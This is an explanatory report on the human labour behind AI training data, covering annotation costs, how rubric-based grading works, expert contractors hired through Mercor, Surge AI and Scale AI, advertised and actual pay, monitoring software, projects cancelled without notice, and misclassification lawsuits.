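A model that judges answers learned to do so partly from annotators, so its cheap labels can be seen as relying on human labour that someone else paid for earlier. OpenAI's contractors had already produced the kind of demonstrations and rankings that made models like text-davinci-003 useful, and Stanford benefited from that work for $500. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that paid access lets competitors "nearly-clone your model without all the hard work" of building a fine-tuning dataset.

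As long as developers want more of the judgements a model can already make, they only have to pay for the human labour once, and those wages soon become a negligible part of the price. A rough estimate of the wages for InstructGPT is $300,000. Charging all of it to Alpaca's 52,000 examples would add $5.77 to each. Spreading it over 100 million answers or labels would add 0.3 cents to each.

But developers often want judgements that existing models don't make well. The language models that labelled Skywork's data had presumably learned from a great deal of human feedback, yet the researchers still needed nine months of new human labelling to get good results from them. Google's researchers needed thousands of human labels just to choose their prompts. They also recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Developers therefore have to pay for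 more human labels when they take on new subjects or policies, though this costs much less than labelling everything by hand.

A model's labels also reflect the judgements of the people it learned from. If it learned mostly from a few dozen contractors, asking it a million more questions won't reveal what people in other countries think. A reward model can average out many of the errors when a thousand annotators make different ones, but when one model labels everything, the same error appears throughout the data.

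The idea of stored labour also overstates how much annotators contributed to what models can do. Google had trained PaLM 2 to follow instructions, but hadn't used reinforcement learning on the versions that did the labelling. In one experiment, the researchers used a single model as both the chatbot and the judge of its own answers. After the model trained on its own scores, people preferred its new answers to its earlier ones 66% of the time. The only new human judgements behind that improvement were the instructions in the prompt. Much of the model's ability to recognise a good answer must have come from pretraining, and so from the writing of millions of people who weren't annotators and whom AI developers mostly never paid.

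## Professionals hired to write and grade answers: Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI

Once models could make simple judgements for a few cents each, developers had less reason to pay people for them. The harder judgements they still needed were beyond most annotators too. A crowdworker can tell whether advice about a barking dog sounds sensible, but not whether a contract clause would hold up in court. Llama 2 already wrote about as well as the annotators Meta had hired to teach it, and the Prolific workers who checked Gemini's sentences misjudged a quarter of them. So developers began hiring lawyers, doctors, engineers and screenwriters, mostly through vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI.

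Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of the workers for The Verge and wrote the most detailed account of this work. Online Journalism Awards' *The Invisible Labor of AI* describes two stories about Mercor, including Dzieza's, and 凤凰网's feature on Mercor appears to be a Chinese version of his article.

### Why developers wanted experts

Dzieza reports that by about the start of 2025, people in the industry worried that progress was levelling off. Training on people's preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A model can make thousands of attempts, and training can reinforce the ones that pass without anyone reading them.

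No such test exists for a legal brief or a marketing plan, so AI companies paid professionals to write detailed criteria for judging the work. They also wanted knowledge that professionals had never put online, because developers had already used most of the open internet. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes, for example, mathematicians annotating formal proofs, lawyers marking up briefs and professors grading essays.

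### One task from start to finish

A lawyer who joins one of these projects first writes a realistic request, perhaps for a letter to a neighbour whose dog barks all night, and attaches the client's diary of the noise. Some laboratories want only requests that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". If the model writes a good letter, the lawyer has to make the request harder, for example by adding a diary entry that contradicts an earlier one.

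The lawyer then writes the ideal letter and a rubric, the list of criteria that make it ideal. On some projects, annotators also write out each step of their reasoning in the style of a chatbot's internal monologue. Other workers review the finished task. Some grade the rubric, and others use it to grade chatbots' answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam.

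Here is an invented rubric for the letter, with the marks for two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dates and times in the diary correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Asks the neighbour to do something specific by a specific date | 3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't claim that the police must remove the dog | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The score for training is the points earned divided by the points available, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5. A language model can do the marking by reading the answer and deciding yes or no for each criterion. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm uses

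score − average score for that request

to decide how to adjust the chatbot. If the average is 0.6, answers like A become more likely and answers like B less likely.

This formula explains the demand for stumpers. If every answer to a request earns full marks, or every answer earns zero, each score equals the average and the chatbot learns nothing. The most useful requests are therefore ones the chatbot handles well only some of the time.

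A rubric takes hours to write but can be reused. Suppose the lawyer spends four hours on the task and a reviewer spends one, both at $150 an hour, for a total of $750. If the chatbot writes 16 answers to the request on each of 20 occasions during training, the rubric costs about $2.34 for each of the 320 answers, plus the small cost of the model that grades them. Paying a lawyer to spend ten minutes grading each answer would cost $25 an answer, or $8,000 in all. At these prices, the rubric is cheaper once it has been used on more than 30 answers.

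However, all 320 answers concern a single letter, so they teach the chatbot much less than 320 different requests would. The rubric also covers only the faults its writer thought of. A letter that met all three criteria but insulted the neighbour would get full marks, and training would make such letters more common. The writer has to choose criteria that the marking model is able to judge. The model can easily check for a sentence about the police, but it might not know enough law to judge whether the letter is "legally sound". Sparrow's annotators likewise agreed more on specific rules than on a general one.

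For some projects, Mercor has teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers create a fictional workplace before anyone writes a request. It gives them email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and they produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business problem, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. One worker described spending several 16-hour days on this work. A second team uses the documents to write requests that the model fails, along with new rubrics and ideal answers.

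Vendors still recruit people without specialist credentials. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan received an email inviting him to join Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's general reasoning. Horgan (2026) describes the offer as a moral dilemma in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*

### The vendors

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in San Francisco in 2023. They first used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying training data because AI developers kept asking for it. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025. By July 2026 it was discussing double that valuation, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Resources Director. Surge AI, which recruits through a site called Data Annotation Tech, reached a valuation of $25 billion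 in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives.

Scale AI is older and supplied labels for OpenAI's first summarisation project. It now recruits chatbot annotators mainly through a platform called Outlier, and claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. In June 2025 Meta invested roughly $14 billion in Scale for a large minority stake, which valued the company at more than $29 billion, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Meta made the deal partly to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The $14 billion bought a stake in the company, so it shouldn't count as spending on annotation.

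### Advertised rates and actual pay

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by PYMNTS. These rates are near the top of the market. For law, the highest median advertised rate on any vendor's platform is $141, according to AITraining.jobs. The table gives the best- and worst-paying platforms between 7 November and 4 December 2026.

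| Field | Highest median advertised rate per hour | Lowest median advertised rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps exist because the platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work. The median advertised rate for red-teaming is $90 an hour for US residents, while Anthropic's crowdworkers earned roughly $15 to $20 an hour for red-teaming in 2022.

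Advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone gets. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's website gives an average rate of $86 an hour and payments of about $2 million a day, and the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. By July 2026 daily payments had passed $4 million, shared among more than 30,000 people. That is at most about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. Many contractors have other jobs and may want only a few hours, but some of those Dzieza interviewed were waiting for more.

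Pay also varies widely around the average. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, and one contractor told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent. Another Mercor project paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to label Instagram videos for Meta.

### What laboratories spend

No AI laboratory has published its spending on human data, so estimates have to start from the vendors' figures. Mercor pays contractors $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its own share comes on top of that. Handshake, a student recruitment site that moved into training data, said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Surge and Scale would add to this, so annual spending of several billion dollars is plausible.

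The Online Journalism Awards entry for Dzieza's stories gives a larger figure, $10 billion a year, but it is unclear whether this covers Mercor or the whole industry. It is very unlikely to cover Mercor alone, because contractors would then have received only about 15% of what clients paid, even at July's higher rate. It may be an estimate for the industry, or a confusion with Mercor's $10 billion valuation. In the investigation itself, Dzieza writes only that AI companies are collectively paying billions.

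Half a dozen AI companies do most of this buying, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama in 2021 were worth about $200,000 in total.

### Projects that stop without notice

A woman Dzieza calls Katya joined Mercor after AI had automated much of the work in her field, content marketing. Two days after she started writing rubrics, Mercor paused the project, then cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

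This instability comes partly from the way laboratories use data. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch, then stop while the laboratory trains on it and measures the effect. The laboratory may then want something slightly different, only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry.

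In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues recommended buying data in batches, which leaves time to check the work. Vendors pass much of the cost of the gaps between batches on to their contractors, whom they don't have to pay when there is no work. A senior employee at one large vendor told Dzieza that every vendor arranges things so that "they don't really make promises to people". Surge often dismisses people without telling them, and they log in to find no tasks.

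In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project, then invited the same people to do the same work for $16 an hour, 24% less than before. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit new people in those states at that rate, but that existing workers there could continue.

Mercor also requires contractors to install monitoring software called Insightful. It tracks their time to the second, and Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive. A television writer called Chris feared losing the job, so he switched the software off while reading instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over the target time. Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop people using AI.

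Time pressure can encourage the cheating that the software is meant to prevent. One retail expert, whose target fell from eight hours a task to five and then three and a half, turned off Insightful and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for requests that would make a chatbot fail. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Her client was paying for human expertise but received chatbot-written requests, at least in part because the vendor had cut the time allowed for each task.

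Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is contract work that can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Her description of the contracts is fair, but it doesn't explain why pay fell for identical work.

### Raters on $15 an hour

Other Americans do more general work for much lower pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. AWU-CWA organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors.

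The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and three unpaid hours averages $13.59 an hour, and someone with eight unpaid hours averages $11.76. The report puts annual earnings at $22,620, which assumes work in all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

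Respondents also described problems that could affect the data. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Even a random sample of 160 data workers would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a survey by a union and an advocacy group may attract people with grievances. So the figures are good evidence that such conditions are common among some American raters, but not good evidence of how common they are across the industry. The report's claim that Americans work under similar conditions to data workers in poorer countries is more accurate about insecurity than about pay, since Sama's Kenyan agents took home less than $1.50 an hour.

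According to Human Resources Director, The Guardian reported in 2025 that one rater at the Google contractor GlobalLogic had seen the limit for a task fall from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Assuming 20 words a sentence, the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study would have needed about an hour to check that much text. Not every sentence contains a claim to check, but raters with 15 minutes must leave many claims unchecked or rely on what sounds right.

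### Contractors or employees

Most of the legal disputes concern whether these workers are really independent contractors. Under California law, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks, while contractors are not. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test:

- the worker is free from its control;
- the work falls outside its usual business;
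- the worker has an independent business in the same trade.

A company must meet all three conditions of the ABC test to classify a worker as an independent contractor. A data vendor would have trouble showing that the work falls outside its usual business, because its business is producing data. Monitoring software and target times also make it harder to prove that workers are free from the company's control. It might be easier to show that a worker has an independent trade if that worker is a practising lawyer who grades answers in the evenings than if they depend on a single platform.

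The first large case began in December 2024, when a former worker, Steve McKinney, sued Scale in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to cut their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, whose lawyers have sued both Scale and Surge, describes unpaid training and tasks that paid nothing if a worker missed the time limit on its page *AI Taskers and Trainers*.

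Scale disputed McKinney's claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 of them qualified, the average payment would be $1,250 before lawyers' fees. Because the parties settled, the court didn't decide whether the workers were employees, so the case gives other vendors' workers no ruling to rely on.

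In January 2025 six Outlier contractors brought a separate case, saying that disturbing material had caused them severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*. Gazetteer SF reported that federal officials had also been investigating whether Scale broke labour law but later dropped the investigation. Scale told the publication that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive".

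Surge has faced a similar misclassification suit since May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the complaint alleges that Surge gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by treating annotators as contractors. Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor within six months. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a startup that supplies trainers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a federal judge in Texas to send a misclassification suit to arbitration. The description fits Mercor. Arbitration is private and often handles workers' claims one at a time, so it rarely settles a question for all of them.

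Mercor's monitoring has also led to at least seven class actions, after a data breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Rulings in workers' favour might also have limited reach. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at Clarkson, compares the vendors with Uber and Lyft a decade ago, but points out that drivers have to be in the city where they work. A data vendor facing stricter rules in California can recruit elsewhere. Mercor chose not to hire new people for the $16 project in states with higher minimum wages, which suggests that a vendor could do this easily.

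### Fewer hours, or more of them?

The price of a simple judgement has clearly fallen, and rubrics have reduced the human time needed for each graded answer. Developers may now buy fewer, more expensive hours of work for any one kind of data, but not across the market as a whole.

InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human work, or an estimated $300,000 in wages. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, which covers about 46,500 hours at its stated average of $86 an hour. If the true average is lower, the number of hours is higher, and even at $200 an hour the total would be 20,000 hours a day. Mercor serves many clients and InstructGPT was one project, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any single developer's spending has grown, but it does suggest that total human work has not fallen.

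Expert work has added to general work more than it has replaced it. Only 30% of the participants on Prolific are experts, according to PYMNTS. Mercor had thousands of people labelling Instagram videos while it recruited physicists.

These expensive hours may soon lose their value. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week could barely finish one by late 2025, because the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or language he chose. If a laboratory pays him by the hour, each rubric now costs three or four times as much. His project ended, and five months later he was still looking for another. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese for Mercor, told a Wall Street Journal podcast that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week.
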